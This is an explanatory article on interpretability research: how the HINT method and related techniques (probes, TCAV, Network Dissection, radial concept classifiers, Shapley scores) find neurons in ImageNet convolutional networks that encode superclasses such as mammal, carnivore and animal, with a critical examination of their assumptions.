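# Recognising animal, mammal and carnivore from hidden neurons: concept classifiers in image networks

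## Hidden neurons and the taxonomy of image classes

A concept classifier is a small model that detects one category, such as *mammal*, from the internal activity of a larger neural network. Researchers fit it after the network has been trained, without changing the network, to find out what the network represents besides its output labels. In image recognition those labels are usually specific ("Siberian husky", "Persian cat", "airliner"), and the training data contain no label as broad as "mammal" or "animal". Even so, a simple classifier over the neurons of one hidden layer can often pick out the mammals. Wang, Lee and Qi (2022) describe *HINT* as the first attempt to link neurons to a whole hierarchy of such categories. They used convolutional networks that date from 2014 to 2016.

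### Feature maps and neurons

A convolutional network passes an image through a series of layers, each with its own set of small filters. A filter slides across the layer's input and produces one number at each position, which is large where the input resembles the filter's pattern. These numbers form a grid called a channel. A layer's stacked channels make up its feature map.

VGG-19, which Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman of Oxford published in 2014, has 16 convolutional layers. Wang and colleagues took most of their worked examples from the 14th, which is called features.30 in PyTorch, the software library from which they took their trained networks. For a standard photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, features.30 outputs 512 channels, each a grid of 14 by 14 values, which makes 100,352 values in all.

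Here, a neuron is a whole channel. The layer features.30 has 512 neurons, and each has 196 values for a given photograph, one per position. Some authors instead count each of the 100,352 values as a neuron, and others call the channel a "unit". Treating the channel as one neuron makes sense because a single filter produces all 196 of its values, so a pattern that raises neuron 445 in the top left corner also raises it in the bottom right.

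The activation vector at a position consists of the values of all 512 neurons there. The feature map is $z \in \mathbb{R}^{512 \times 14 \times 14}$, and the activation vector at row $i$ and column $j$ is $z_{:,i,j} \in \mathbb{R}^{512}$. Wang and colleagues train their concept classifiers on such vectors, so a photograph of a husky on a lawn can supply up to 196 of them, some from the dog and some from the grass. Neighbouring positions lie 16 pixels apart in the photograph, but each value in features.30 depends on a window 188 pixels wide, which is most of the picture, so a vector from the lawn may well contain some information about the dog.

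### The taxonomy behind the labels

The labels come from *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009), a collection of photographs built on WordNet, a database of English words. WordNet groups synonyms such as "car" and "automobile" into single entries and links the entries by several relations. The relevant relation here is "is-a", which links husky to dog and dog to canine. The subset most image networks train on has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet*. These 1,000 are called leaf classes because they are at the ends of WordNet's branches.

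Training doesn't use the branches of the taxonomy. Each leaf class is a number from 0 to 999, such as 249 for the malamute and 250 for the Siberian husky. The training penalty is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. It doesn't depend on how the network divides the remaining probability among the other classes. Mistaking a Siberian husky for a malamute therefore gets the same penalty as mistaking it for an airliner, provided the correct class gets the same probability in both cases.

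Deng and colleagues give one branch as an example: mammal, placental, carnivore, canine, dog, working dog, husky. Wang and colleagues use fewer specific levels and more general ones, going from husky through canine, carnivore, mammal, vertebrate and animal to "whole", a very broad WordNet entry that includes animal, person and plant. Is-a links chain together, so every photograph labelled "husky" can also be labelled "carnivore" and "vertebrate" without new annotation. *Creating a custom dataset by superclassing ImageNet*, a guide to the robustness software library, shows how to do this by choosing the WordNet identifier of a superclass and collecting all the leaf classes below it. The derived labels are probably more accurate than the originals, because an annotator who confuses a Siamese cat with a Burmese one has still identified a carnivore.

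Calling WordNet a tree is a simplification, because an entry in the full graph can have several parents. Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) note this in *Hypernym Bias* and use a version trimmed to a tree for part of their work. Dogs, for example, belong to the group of domesticated animals as well as to the chain from canine to mammal. The supplement to *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, which counts leaf classes by branch, lists 123 classes of domesticated animals, which matches the number of dog breeds plus five kinds of house cat.

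Two of WordNet's category names are misleading. *Carnivore* means a group of mammals, roughly the order Carnivora, and has little to do with diet. The great white shark, Nile crocodile, bald eagle and killer whale are all meat-eaters with their own leaf classes, but none is a carnivore in this sense, while the giant panda, which lives on bamboo, is. *Animal* excludes people, because *person* is a separate entry beside it. A photograph of a crowd is therefore a negative example for both *animal* and *mammal*, although biologists class humans as both. The published count of 130 canines is right only if it includes the hyena, which is more closely related to cats than to dogs.

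### How much of *mammal* is dog

A classifier for a superclass learns from the classes it contains, so the class counts matter. The first 398 classes in the list, numbered 0 to 397, are animals, and the supplement to *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* gives the same total. Of these leaf classes, 337 are vertebrates, including 218 mammals, 59 birds and 36 reptiles. The whole organism branch has 410 leaf classes, and the 12 that are not animals cover all other living things, including people.

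The supplement has no row for carnivores, but the class list contains 158 of them: 130 canines, 13 felines, 4 bears, the mongoose and the meerkat, 7 members of the weasel and skunk group, and 2 pandas. This count assumes that WordNet classifies the sea lion as an aquatic mammal and not as a carnivore. Including it would raise the count to 159 and change little in what follows.

Dog breeds fill classes 151 to 268, which makes 118 leaf classes, the figure that *Evaluating machine accuracy on ImageNet* also gives. The list is much coarser elsewhere, with only one class each for "ant", "bee" and "goose".

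| Superclass | Leaf classes | Share that are dog breeds | F1 score of a pure dog detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 398 | 30% | 0.46 |
| vertebrate | 337 | 35% | 0.52 |
| mammal | 218 | 54% | 0.70 |
| carnivore | 158 | 75% | 0.86 |
| canine | 130 | 91% | 0.95 |

*Mammal* contains 118 dog classes and 100 others, and *carnivore* contains 118 dog classes and 40 others. The last column shows why a good score may not be evidence of a general category. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of a classifier's detections that are right) and recall (the fraction of true cases it detects). Suppose a classifier responds to every dog and nothing else, and each class has the same number of images. Its precision for *carnivore* is perfect, since every dog is a carnivore, and its recall is 118/158. For any superclass of $n$ leaf classes that includes all the dogs, its F1 score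 is $2 \cdot 118/(118 + n)$. This gives 0.86 for *carnivore*, which most people would call a success, although the classifier misses every cat and every bear. The same classifier does badly on *animal*. Different proportions of images would change these scores, but a test of *carnivore* or *mammal* shows little until someone checks the classifier on the members that are not dogs.

### From single concepts to a hierarchy

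The question is whether a network trained only on leaf classes contains the category *mammal*, and if so in which neurons. "Contains" has to mean more than having the information, because the pixels already contain all the information the network will ever have about whether the photograph shows a mammal. We can compute a mammal score by adding up the network's output probabilities for the 218 mammal classes, but this takes only WordNet and some arithmetic, and we learn nothing about the hidden layers from it.

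Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, supplied one. They started from the data processing inequality: if $Y$ depends on $X$, and $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$, where $I$ is mutual information. Later layers can therefore lose information about the image but never add any. What can improve is the form. Their illustration is a photograph of a lion, shown once as a dump of raw bytes and once as a picture. The bytes hold more information, but only the picture would help a person get away in time. So they asked how well a *linear* classifier does on the activations $h_k$ of each layer $k$,

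$$f_k(h_k) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b),$$

and trained the weights $W$ and $b$ while the network stayed fixed. They called these classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers placed at many points at once. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, the probes' error on held-out images fell from 0.99 on the raw input to 0.94 after the first block of layers and 0.31 after the sixteenth, with hardly a step in the wrong direction. All these probes predicted the original leaf classes. Alain and Bengio remarked, though, that any other set of labels would do, and *mammal* is such a label.

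A probe of this kind reads a whole layer, whereas *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) examined single neurons, using images annotated for objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) describes the scoring. For each neuron, the method finds the positions where its value lies in the extreme upper tail, then divides the area that this region shares with the annotated region by the area that the two cover together. If the score exceeds a fixed threshold, the neuron counts as a detector for the concept. Bau and colleagues also tested whether random mixtures of neurons would match human concepts as often as single neurons do. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer paper on the same method, reports that single neurons are significantly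 more interpretable than one would expect of an arbitrary set of axes. Had random mixtures done equally well, a list of "the mammal neurons" would depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinate system.

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, went back to whole layers and let the user choose the concept. As Gupta and Narayanan explain it, the user collects images that show the concept, stripes for instance, and a second set that does not. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in layer $l$, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary, $v$, is the concept activation vector. Then comes a step that probes lack. For an image $x$ of some class $k$, such as zebra, one computes

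$$S(x) = \nabla h_k(f_l(x)) \cdot v,$$

where $f_l(x)$ is the activation and $h_k$ the network's score for the class. A positive value means that a small push towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. TCAV combines the signs over many zebra images into one number, so it tests whether the network's output responds to the concept, where a probe tests only whether the concept is readable.

None of these methods relates one concept to another. A user could train TCAV vectors for dog and mammal, but the method would not connect them. Gupta and Narayanan classify Network Dissection and concept activation vectors as non-hierarchical and HINT as hierarchical. In HINT, Wang and colleagues train a linear classifier for each WordNet concept on activation vectors from the same layer and score how much every neuron contributes to each concept, so one can check whether the same neurons matter for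 *carnivore*, *mammal* and *animal*.

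## Training a classifier for one concept on one hidden layer

Training a classifier for *mammal* requires activation vectors that come from mammals and others that don't. ImageNet labels whole photographs, so the label "Siberian husky" doesn't indicate which of a photograph's 196 vectors from features.30 lie on the dog. Wang and colleagues sort the vectors using the network's own gradients, so HINT needs no annotation beyond the leaf labels and WordNet.

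### From the husky score to a responsible region

Let $f^c$ be the network's score for the photograph's leaf class $c$, here the Siberian husky, before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. HINT starts by differentiating this score with respect to every value in the feature map:

$$s_{:,i,j} = \frac{\partial f^c}{\partial z_{:,i,j}}.$$

Each of the 512 entries of $s_{:,i,j}$ is the rate at which the husky score changes as one neuron's value at that position increases. Saliency methods normally carry this calculation back to the pixels to show which parts of a picture influenced the output. Wang and colleagues stop at the hidden layer, which gives them saliency values for each of the 14 by 14 positions whose vectors they want to sort.

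They then take the Euclidean norm of the 512 entries at each position and rescale the resulting 196 numbers to lie between 0 and 1. Positions at 0.5 or above form the responsible region, and the rest are background.

Take a feature map of only two by two positions, with norms of 0.9 and 0.6 in the top row and 0.3 and 0.1 in the bottom row. Dividing by the largest gives 1.00, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.11, so the top row is the responsible region. (Wang and colleagues don't specify the formula for rescaling. Stretching the values so that the smallest becomes 0 gives 1.00, 0.63, 0.25 and 0, and the same two positions survive.)

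The cut-off is relative to the strongest position in the same photograph. If the top left norm were 1.5 instead of 0.9, the top right position would fall to 0.40 and join the background, even though its own norm had not changed. A very strong gradient at a dog's eye can therefore cause most of the dog to be labelled as background. Every photograph also has at least one responsible position, even if the network doesn't recognise the animal in it.

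The norm also discards the signs of the entries, so a position where more activation would lower the husky score counts as much as one where it would raise the score. "Responsible" here means that the score is sensitive to the position, in either direction. The supplement by Wang and colleagues lists four other ways to combine the entries, including a "filter norm" that keeps only the positive ones.

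### Five saliency methods

The plain gradient is only one option. Wang and colleagues adapted five saliency methods to hidden layers:

| Method | What it computes at the hidden layer |
|---|---|
| Vanilla backpropagation | The gradient of the class score |
| Gradient × input | The gradient times the neuron's value |
| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, without the entries for which the gradient one layer up is negative |
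| Integrated gradients | The gradient averaged over images between a baseline and the photograph, then scaled by the layer's activations |
| SmoothGrad | The gradient averaged over copies of the photograph with random noise added |

They trained concept classifiers with each of the five methods and report that all five locate objects well. They support this with example images but no scores, which is enough to rule out a gross failure of any one method but not smaller differences between them.

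Guided backpropagation is the one doubtful method on the list. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a sanity test that replaces a network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards. A saliency map that reflects what the network has learned should change, but the map from guided backpropagation hardly did. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with a classifier that separates *junco*, a small bird, from background on features.8, an early layer. The fewer layers they randomised, the more closely the classifier's regions gathered on the beak and tail, and they conclude that guided backpropagation passes the test at hidden layers. One kind of bird is weak evidence for that conclusion. The test does show that the selection of regions matters, because randomising only the layers after features.8 leaves its activations unchanged, so any change in the classifier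 must come from the positions it was given.

### An *animal* region without an *animal* output

Wang and colleagues explain in their supplement that they take the gradient of the score for the photograph's own leaf class, whenever that class is the concept $e$ or lies below it. Their main text writes this as the gradient of $f^e$, the network's score for $e$, but the network has no score for *animal* because all 1,000 outputs are leaf classes.

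A husky photograph therefore has the same responsible region for *husky*, *canine*, *mammal* and *animal*, but the higher-level concepts draw on more photographs. The positives for *animal* combine the responsible regions from every animal class, such as those that raise or lower the husky score in husky photographs and the snail score in snail photographs. If the network distinguishes huskies from other dogs mainly by the face, the husky photographs contribute faces. The fur on the flank may end up in the background set, even though it would be ample evidence of an animal.

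Differentiating the summed probability of all 398 animal classes would avoid this, because it would pick out the positions that make the photograph look like an animal of any kind. HINT doesn't use this sum, so its *animal* classifier is better described as a detector of whatever identifies the individual species, pooled over many species. Dogs are heavily represented in that pool, as they are among the leaf classes.

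### Fitting the weights

With the vectors sorted, Wang and colleagues fit a linear classifier

$$L_e(r) = \sigma(\alpha^\top r), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where $r$ is the activation vector at one position and $\alpha$ holds one weight per neuron. Training adjusts $\alpha$ until $L_e(r)$ is close to 1 for vectors from the concept's responsible regions and close to 0 for the negatives.

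Suppose the layer in the two-by-two example has just three neurons, and training has produced the weights $\alpha = (1.2, -0.8, 0.4)$ for *mammal*. If the top left vector is $(2.0, 0.5, 1.0)$, the weighted sum is $2.4 - 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.4$, and $\sigma(2.4)$ is about 0.92. A background vector of $(0.2, 1.5, 0.5)$ gives $0.24 - 1.2 + 0.2 = -0.76$ and a confidence of about 0.32. The scores differ mainly because the first neuron adds 2.4 to the top left sum, while the second subtracts 1.2 from the background sum. In a layer of 512 neurons, the weights alone are not enough to find the few that matter, so Wang and colleagues use Shapley values.

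The formula has no constant term, so a position where every neuron's activation is zero gets a confidence of 0.5. Most linear classifiers of this kind, including those behind concept activation vectors, add a constant that training can adjust.

The gradients are needed only to build the training set. The finished classifier can score all 196 positions of a new photograph without a label, producing a 14 by 14 map of where it detects a mammal. Wang and colleagues needed 10 to 20 minutes per concept to collect feature maps and saliency maps, one or two minutes to sort the regions, and one to three minutes to train the classifier.

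According to the README for Wang and colleagues' code, the photographs come from ImageNet's training set, on which the network was trained. A network usually separates its training images more cleanly than new ones, so a strict test of a concept classifier would use photographs on which neither the network nor the classifier was trained.

### What *mammal* is trained against

For the negatives, Wang and colleagues use the responsible regions of all other concepts in the hierarchy, plus the background. Taken literally, this can't work, because the other concepts include *canine* and *animal*, and a husky's vectors belong to both as well as to *mammal*. In their hierarchy, a husky falls under six concepts, from *canine* up to *whole*, so the *mammal* classifier would receive each husky vector once as a positive example and five times as a negative one. Even a classifier that accepted every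 such vector would have a precision of one in six on them and an F1 score of 0.29.

Wang and colleagues report an F1 score of about 0.8 for *mammal* on features.30. They very probably left photographs of mammals out of the negatives for *mammal*, even if those photographs also belonged to other concepts. But neither the paper nor the supplement states this rule, and the README gives only the order in which to run the scripts. Anyone repeating the work should choose a rule explicitly. The sensible one is to count a responsible region against $e$ only if its leaf class doesn't lie below $e$, so a husky wouldn't count against *mammal* but a lizard would.

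Under that rule the task changes with the concept level. Every concept is trained against background, but the hardest negatives are its closest relatives, and the class counts in the taxonomy show who they are:

| Concept | Closest leaf classes outside it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| canine | 28 other carnivores | cats, bears, weasels |
| carnivore | 60 other mammals | apes, hoofed animals, whales |
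| mammal | 119 other vertebrates | birds, reptiles, fish |
| vertebrate | 61 other animals | insects, spiders, snails |
| animal | 12 other living things | plants, fungi, people |
| whole | none in the hierarchy drawn | background only |

The *bird* classifier has to distinguish birds from 339 other animal classes, but the only negative examples for *whole* are background positions that the saliency method rejected in the same photographs. The *whole* classifier is therefore in effect learning to reproduce the saliency mask.

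The choice of negatives matters when comparing neurons across levels. A neuron that responds to eyes, for example, would help separate *animal* from plants and background, so it would get a large weight for *animal*. It would do little to separate *bird* from lizards and dogs, so its weight for *bird* could be close to zero, although birds have eyes. A change in the important neurons from one level to the next may therefore reflect the change in negatives as much as any difference in how the network represents the two concepts. Training every level against the same negatives, such as background and manufactured objects, would separate the two explanations. Wang and colleagues report no such comparison.

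The background set is impure too, because it holds every position below the cut-off. This can include a husky's legs and tail, which then count as evidence against *mammal*. But background negatives also help keep a classifier for an animal from learning the ground the animal stands on. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, examined concept classifiers that other researchers had trained for sheep, cow and elephant on a network for recognising places. They sorted photographs by each classifier's output and found dirt fields at the top, such as a horse race track. They interpreted this as the network having merged the separate species into a more general "animal" concept. Given the photographs, it seems at least as likely that the classifiers had learned to detect dirt. HINT's background negatives protect against this only as far as the saliency method does, because if bare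 earth raises the score for a leaf class, earth goes into the positives.

Researchers usually train concept activation vectors with random photographs as negatives. *Explaining Explainability* (2024), for instance, uses random images from the same distribution as the network's training data. This is harmless for "striped", because few random photographs show stripes. It would be a serious mistake for a superclass such as *animal*, because about 40% of the leaf classes in ImageNet are animals, so about 40% of the random negatives would be too.

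Random drawing also makes the resulting vector less reproducible. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes how the vector depends on which random examples were drawn and on chance in training the classifier. HINT's negatives come from the hierarchy, but anyone who samples photographs from it faces the same variation, so it would be worth training each classifier several times to see which weights stay stable.

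Accuracy can also be misleading when the classes are imbalanced. Birds make up 59 of the 1,000 leaf classes, so with equal numbers of photographs per class, a classifier that always answered "not a bird" would be right 94% of the time. Including background positions would raise that figure. *α-TCAV* (2026) notes that under extreme imbalance the error of such a majority-class classifier approaches zero. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting F1 scores, since a classifier that never detects a bird has zero recall and therefore an F1 score of zero.

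### One vector per position or one per image

HINT could have skipped the saliency step by using one vector for each photograph. Kim and colleagues do this for TCAV in the 2017 preprint *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, where they flatten the whole feature map into a single vector. For features.30, that vector would have 100,352 values per image, and the classifier would need as many weights.

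Flattening keeps a separate weight for each neuron at each position. Neuron 445 in the top left corner and neuron 445 in the bottom right become unrelated inputs, so a classifier trained on photographs with the dog on the left may do badly when the dog is on the right. *Explaining Explainability* lists this spatial dependence among the weaknesses of concept activation vectors. Flattening also produces 100,352 weights. With that many weights and only a few hundred photographs, a linear classifier can nearly always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they were assigned at random. HINT uses the same 512 weights at every position, so three photographs supply more vectors than there are weights, although neighbouring vectors are far from independent.

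A common compromise is to average each neuron over all positions, which leaves 512 values per photograph and removes the dependence on location. Averaging weakens the signal from small animals. If a neuron has the value 2.0 at the ten positions that cover a distant bird and 0 at the other 186, its average is 0.10. The averaged vector also mixes in the sky, and a classifier trained on such vectors gets no examples of a single position on a bird. HINT's vectors avoid this dilution, but HINT depends on the saliency method to choose the right ones.

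### Linear and non-linear classifiers

Wang and colleagues mention decision trees and Gaussian mixtures as possible concept classifiers and choose the linear form as the simplest. This choice assumes that a flat boundary can separate the concept from everything else. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, explain why this need not be true, using the example of a network that classifies tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Because the network's last layer is linear, training forces the four classes into positions where flat boundaries separate them, but it doesn't force the striped animals, tigers and zebras, onto the same side of a flat boundary from the other two.

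To see how this can fail, place the four classes at the corners of a square: tigers at $(0,0)$, zebras at $(1,1)$, lions at $(1,0)$ and cows at $(0,1)$. A straight line can cut off any single corner, so each class is easy to separate from the other three. But for any linear score $g$, constant term included,

$$g(0,0) + g(1,1) = g(1,0) + g(0,1).$$

If $g$ is positive for tigers and zebras, the left side is positive, so $g$ can't be negative for both lions and cows. Like "striped", a superclass such as *mammal* is a union of leaf classes that the network wasn't trained to put on the same side of any boundary.

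Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the flat boundary with a support vector classifier that uses a radial kernel. The kernel $\kappa(h, h')$ is large when two activation vectors are close together, and the idea is to compare how densely positive and negative examples surround a new vector $h$:

$$\rho(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(h, h_n^{+}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(h, h_n^{-}).$$

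Tigers and zebras can then form two separate clusters, and a vector near either one counts as striped. The support vector classifier uses a version of this rule that keeps only some of the examples.

They compared the radial classifiers with linear ones on three networks, for handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird species, using 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept. The radial classifiers were substantially more accurate on held-out examples, especially in the later layers. They attribute this to the earlier layers having more dimensions, which makes linear separation easier, while in later layers the number of dimensions falls towards the number of examples. HINT has far more vectors than neurons, so by this reasoning the number of dimensions doesn't guarantee that *mammal* is linearly separable.

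They also report that their scores correlate better with human annotation than TCAV's do. For the bird network, the correlation with the true share of a class's images that show a concept was 0.86, against 0.52 for TCAV. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because their score directly estimates that share by taking the fraction of a class's images that fall in the concept's region. TCAV measures whether a push towards the concept would raise the class score, and there is no reason for that to equal the share.

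*In Search of Meaning*, by Bíla and Farkaš, applies the same radial classifiers to each layer of a three-layer network for handwritten digits. Accuracy on four human-chosen concepts rose towards the output. It was higher still for clusters that an algorithm had found in the activations, as expected, since the points in a cluster lie close together. Bíla and Farkaš treat the separability of a human concept as an assumption to be tested, and the separability of superclasses should be tested too.

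#### A relation that the linear classifier missed

It is hard to tell from natural photographs whether a linear classifier has missed something, so Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili built a dataset in which they knew the answer. They wrote "dog" on every ImageNet photograph of a dog and "cat" on every one of a cat, in white letters of varying size and angle, then trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on these images. By design, an image belonged to the class *dog* exactly when it lacked the caption "cat".

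Next they trained two concept classifiers for the caption "cat" on the network's third layer. One was linear. The other was a copy of the network from that layer onwards, initialised with the original weights and retrained to detect the caption. They ran each classifier alongside the original network on unlabelled images and looked for counterexamples to four possible logical relations between caption and class. The score for each relation runs from 0 to 1, with about 0.5 when caption and class are unrelated. The non-linear classifier gave 0.78 for "a dog never has the caption *cat*" and 0.89 for "whatever lacks the caption *cat* is a dog". With the linear classifier, all four relations scored about the same, so the scores did not show the designed relation.

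The linear classifier probably fails because a written word is a particular arrangement of strokes, and the third layer still mostly represents strokes. Adding up evidence from strokes isn't enough to tell "cat" from "dog" when the letters can be rotated and resized. The result covers only one layer of one network, and the training examples for the caption were captions over scrambled pixels, so both classifiers also had to handle a change of background. Still, it clearly shows that a linear classifier's failure doesn't prove that the information is missing.

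A non-linear classifier didn't solve every problem. On the fifth layer, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili computed the derivative that TCAV uses, for the same caption and the class *dog*. With the linear classifier, it was positive on every test image, as if the word "cat" made the class *dog* more likely, and the non-linear classifier gave similar results. Derivatives describe only small changes around one point, and HINT also uses them to select regions.

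#### The price of flexibility

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili argue that a classifier with the same structure as the original network's remaining layers should be able to learn any concept the network uses, because those layers must be able to extract it. If the classifier fails to learn a concept, that concept can't have influenced the output. Provided there were enough training examples, this makes their classifier a good way to show that a concept is absent.

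It is a poor instrument for showing that a layer has already formed the concept. The copied layers are retrained, and they may compute something that the original layers never compute. At the input the copy would be a complete image network, and it could learn *mammal* from raw pixels. A success there would be a fact about the classifier and the training labels. The linear form leaves the classifier very little to do beyond weighing and adding, so when it succeeds, most of the work of separating mammals from other things happened in the layers below. (Whether that amounts to a category *mammal* in the network is a harder matter, which needs controls.)

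A linear classifier also suits HINT's aim of connecting concepts with neurons, because it gives each neuron one weight that has the same meaning for every input. Crabbé and van der Schaar concede that a curved boundary has no obvious equivalent of a concept vector. With such a boundary, the same neuron can count for *mammal* near one cluster and against it near another. Shapley values can still give that neuron an overall score, but the score averages over its different roles.

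I would keep the linear classifier for HINT's purpose and also train a radial one. If the radial classifier does much better on held-out photographs, the concept probably lies in several clusters, and a list of its most important neurons would then be incomplete.

### Concepts out of HINT's reach

Wang and colleagues state that HINT can't handle concepts that are missing from the hierarchy and isn't effective for concepts more specific than the leaf classes. Both limits follow from how HINT collects positives. Every responsible region inherits its concepts from a leaf label. The husky label is the same for puppies and adults and refers to the whole dog, so HINT can't collect examples of "husky puppy" or "husky's ear". It can't collect examples of "striped" either, because some house cats have stripes and others don't, and no is-a link records which.

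HINT's procedure works for any group of leaf classes, whether or not WordNet has an entry for it. For example, a user could train a classifier for meat-eaters by listing the sharks, crocodiles and eagles along with most of the carnivores. But HINT can't divide a leaf class. To do that, the user has to supply new labelled images, as TCAV requires for every concept.

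## Finding the few neurons that carry a concept

A *mammal* classifier on features.30 has 512 weights, and ordinary training leaves almost none of them at exactly zero. To find the neurons that carry the concept, one has to score each neuron and decide how many of the highest-ranked ones to keep. Wang and colleagues score neurons with a version of the Shapley value. They then take the top ten or twenty because, as they acknowledge, one can't tell from the scores how many neurons are responsible.

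### Why large weights mislead

The score that takes the least computation is the size of a neuron's weight. One problem is that a neuron whose values run from 0 to 100 needs only a hundredth of the weight to have the same effect as one whose values run from 0 to 1. Rescaling all neurons to the same spread before training solves this.

Correlation is harder to deal with. Suppose two neurons both respond to fur and always have the same value $x$, and the best classifier adds $2x$ to its sum from the pair. The weights $(2, 0)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(5, -3)$ all add $2x$, so they give identical confidences on every photograph. But the second neuron looks irrelevant with $(2, 0)$ and like evidence against mammals with $(5, -3)$. Real neurons are rarely exact copies, but if two are close, their weights are almost as arbitrary.

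A neuron that has nothing to do with mammals can also get a large weight. If one neuron's value is $m + c$, where $m$ is high on mammals and $c$ is the local contrast of the picture, and another neuron's value is just $c$, then subtracting the second from the first leaves $m$, so the classifier uses the weights 1 and −1. The contrast neuron can't separate mammals from other objects by itself, yet its weight is as large in magnitude as the other's. Whether it "carries" *mammal* depends partly on the definition, and different scoring methods give different answers.

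Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning*, trained small networks on handwritten digits, switched off many combinations of hidden neurons, and computed each neuron's average effect on accuracy. In networks with up to 50 hidden neurons and no penalty on large weights, this effect had almost no correlation with the mean size of the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. With an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the absolute weights to the training loss, the correlation was high. These are weights inside a network, so the result applies to concept classifiers only by analogy, but it suggests that weight size is a better guide to a neuron's importance after training with a penalty.

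### Shapley values for neurons

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint gain among the players. Here the players are the neurons in a set $D$, and $v(S)$ is the classifier's confidence when only the neurons in the subset $S$ keep their real values. The share of neuron $d$ is

$$\phi_d = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{d\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{d\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

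The term in brackets is the change in confidence from adding $d$ to $S$. The factor in front averages this change over all subsets of each size, then over the sizes.

Take the three-neuron *mammal* classifier from before, with weights $(1.2, -0.8, 0.4)$ and the activation vector $(2.0, 0.5, 1.0)$. To keep the arithmetic short, neurons outside the subset get the value 0. For the first neuron there are four subsets to try:

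| Other neurons kept | Confidence without the first neuron | Confidence with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| second | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| third | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| second and third | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.42 |

The Shapley values of the three neurons are 0.415, −0.064 and 0.066, in order. They add up to 0.417, the difference between the full confidence of 0.917 and the 0.5 that the classifier gives when all neurons are at 0. Game theorists call this property efficiency.

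With 512 neurons there are about $7 \times 10^{153}$ subsets for each neuron, so Wang and colleagues sample. For an activation vector $r$ they draw a random subset $S_i$ of the other neurons, keep its values and replace all remaining values with random ones. They compute the confidence once with $d$ kept and once with $d$ randomised too, and they repeat this $M$ times. The score of neuron $d$ for concept $e$ is then an average over all $N$ vectors, from the responsible regions of every concept and from the background:

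$$\phi = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{r}\left|\,\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Bigl(L_e^{\langle S_i \cup d\rangle}(r) - L_e^{\langle S_i\rangle}(r)\Bigr)\right|.$$

They don't state how they draw the subsets, and this affects what the score means. A Shapley value requires drawing the size of the subset first, with all sizes equally likely. If a coin flip instead decides whether to include each of the 511 other neurons, nearly every subset contains between 220 and 290 of them. The average without the absolute value is then the Banzhaf value. For a linear classifier, the two methods probably rank the neurons similarly.

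### One fixed classifier or many retrained ones

Wang and colleagues write that $L_e^{\langle S\rangle}$ is a classifier "re-trained" with the neurons in $S$ unchanged and the others randomised. It is more usual to train one classifier on all neurons and then feed it partly randomised vectors. The two procedures measure different things, as the pair of identical fur neurons shows.

Suppose training has settled on the weights $(2, 0)$. If we keep the classifier fixed, the second neuron has no effect in any subset, so its score is zero. If we retrain the classifier for every subset, the two neurons are equally useful on their own and neither adds anything when the other is present, so each gets half the credit. Retraining therefore measures how much information a neuron adds to the others, while a fixed classifier only shows how much that classifier depends on the neuron.

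For a fixed linear classifier, the Shapley value hardly improves on the weights. Write the sum before the sigmoid as $\sum_j \alpha_j r_j$ and let $\mu_d$ be the mean of the random values that replace neuron $d$. Keeping the real value of $d$ changes the sum on average by

$$\alpha_d\,(r_d - \mu_d),$$

which doesn't depend on the subset at all. Averaging the absolute value over many vectors gives the size of the weight times the typical spread of the neuron. That corrects for scale and leaves the problem of correlation where it was. Only the sigmoid makes the subset matter, because the same push has less effect when the classifier is already confident: adding 2 to a sum of 0 raises the confidence by 0.38, and adding 2 to a sum of 3 raises it by 0.04.

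The reported computing times suggest that the classifier was fixed, not retrained for each subset of neurons. Computing all the Shapley values for a concept took about five minutes on one graphics card, and training a single classifier took at least a minute. Even with only ten subsets per neuron, retraining would mean training 10,240 classifiers, which would take about a week at a minute each. Retraining could be much faster on a small sample of vectors, but each classifier would have to train in about 0.03 seconds to fit within the five minutes. If the classifier was fixed, the paper's claim that the score accounts for collaboration between neurons is largely wrong.

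Retraining also has a drawback, because it splits credit among neurons that are near copies of each other. If there are ten, each gets about a tenth of the credit, so all ten can rank below the top twenty even though together they matter more than any neuron on the list.

### Absolute values and lost signs

The absolute-value bars in HINT's formula discard the sign of each neuron's contribution. In the three-neuron example, the second neuron lowers the confidence by 0.064 and the third raises it by 0.066, yet the formula would rate them almost equally important for *mammal*.

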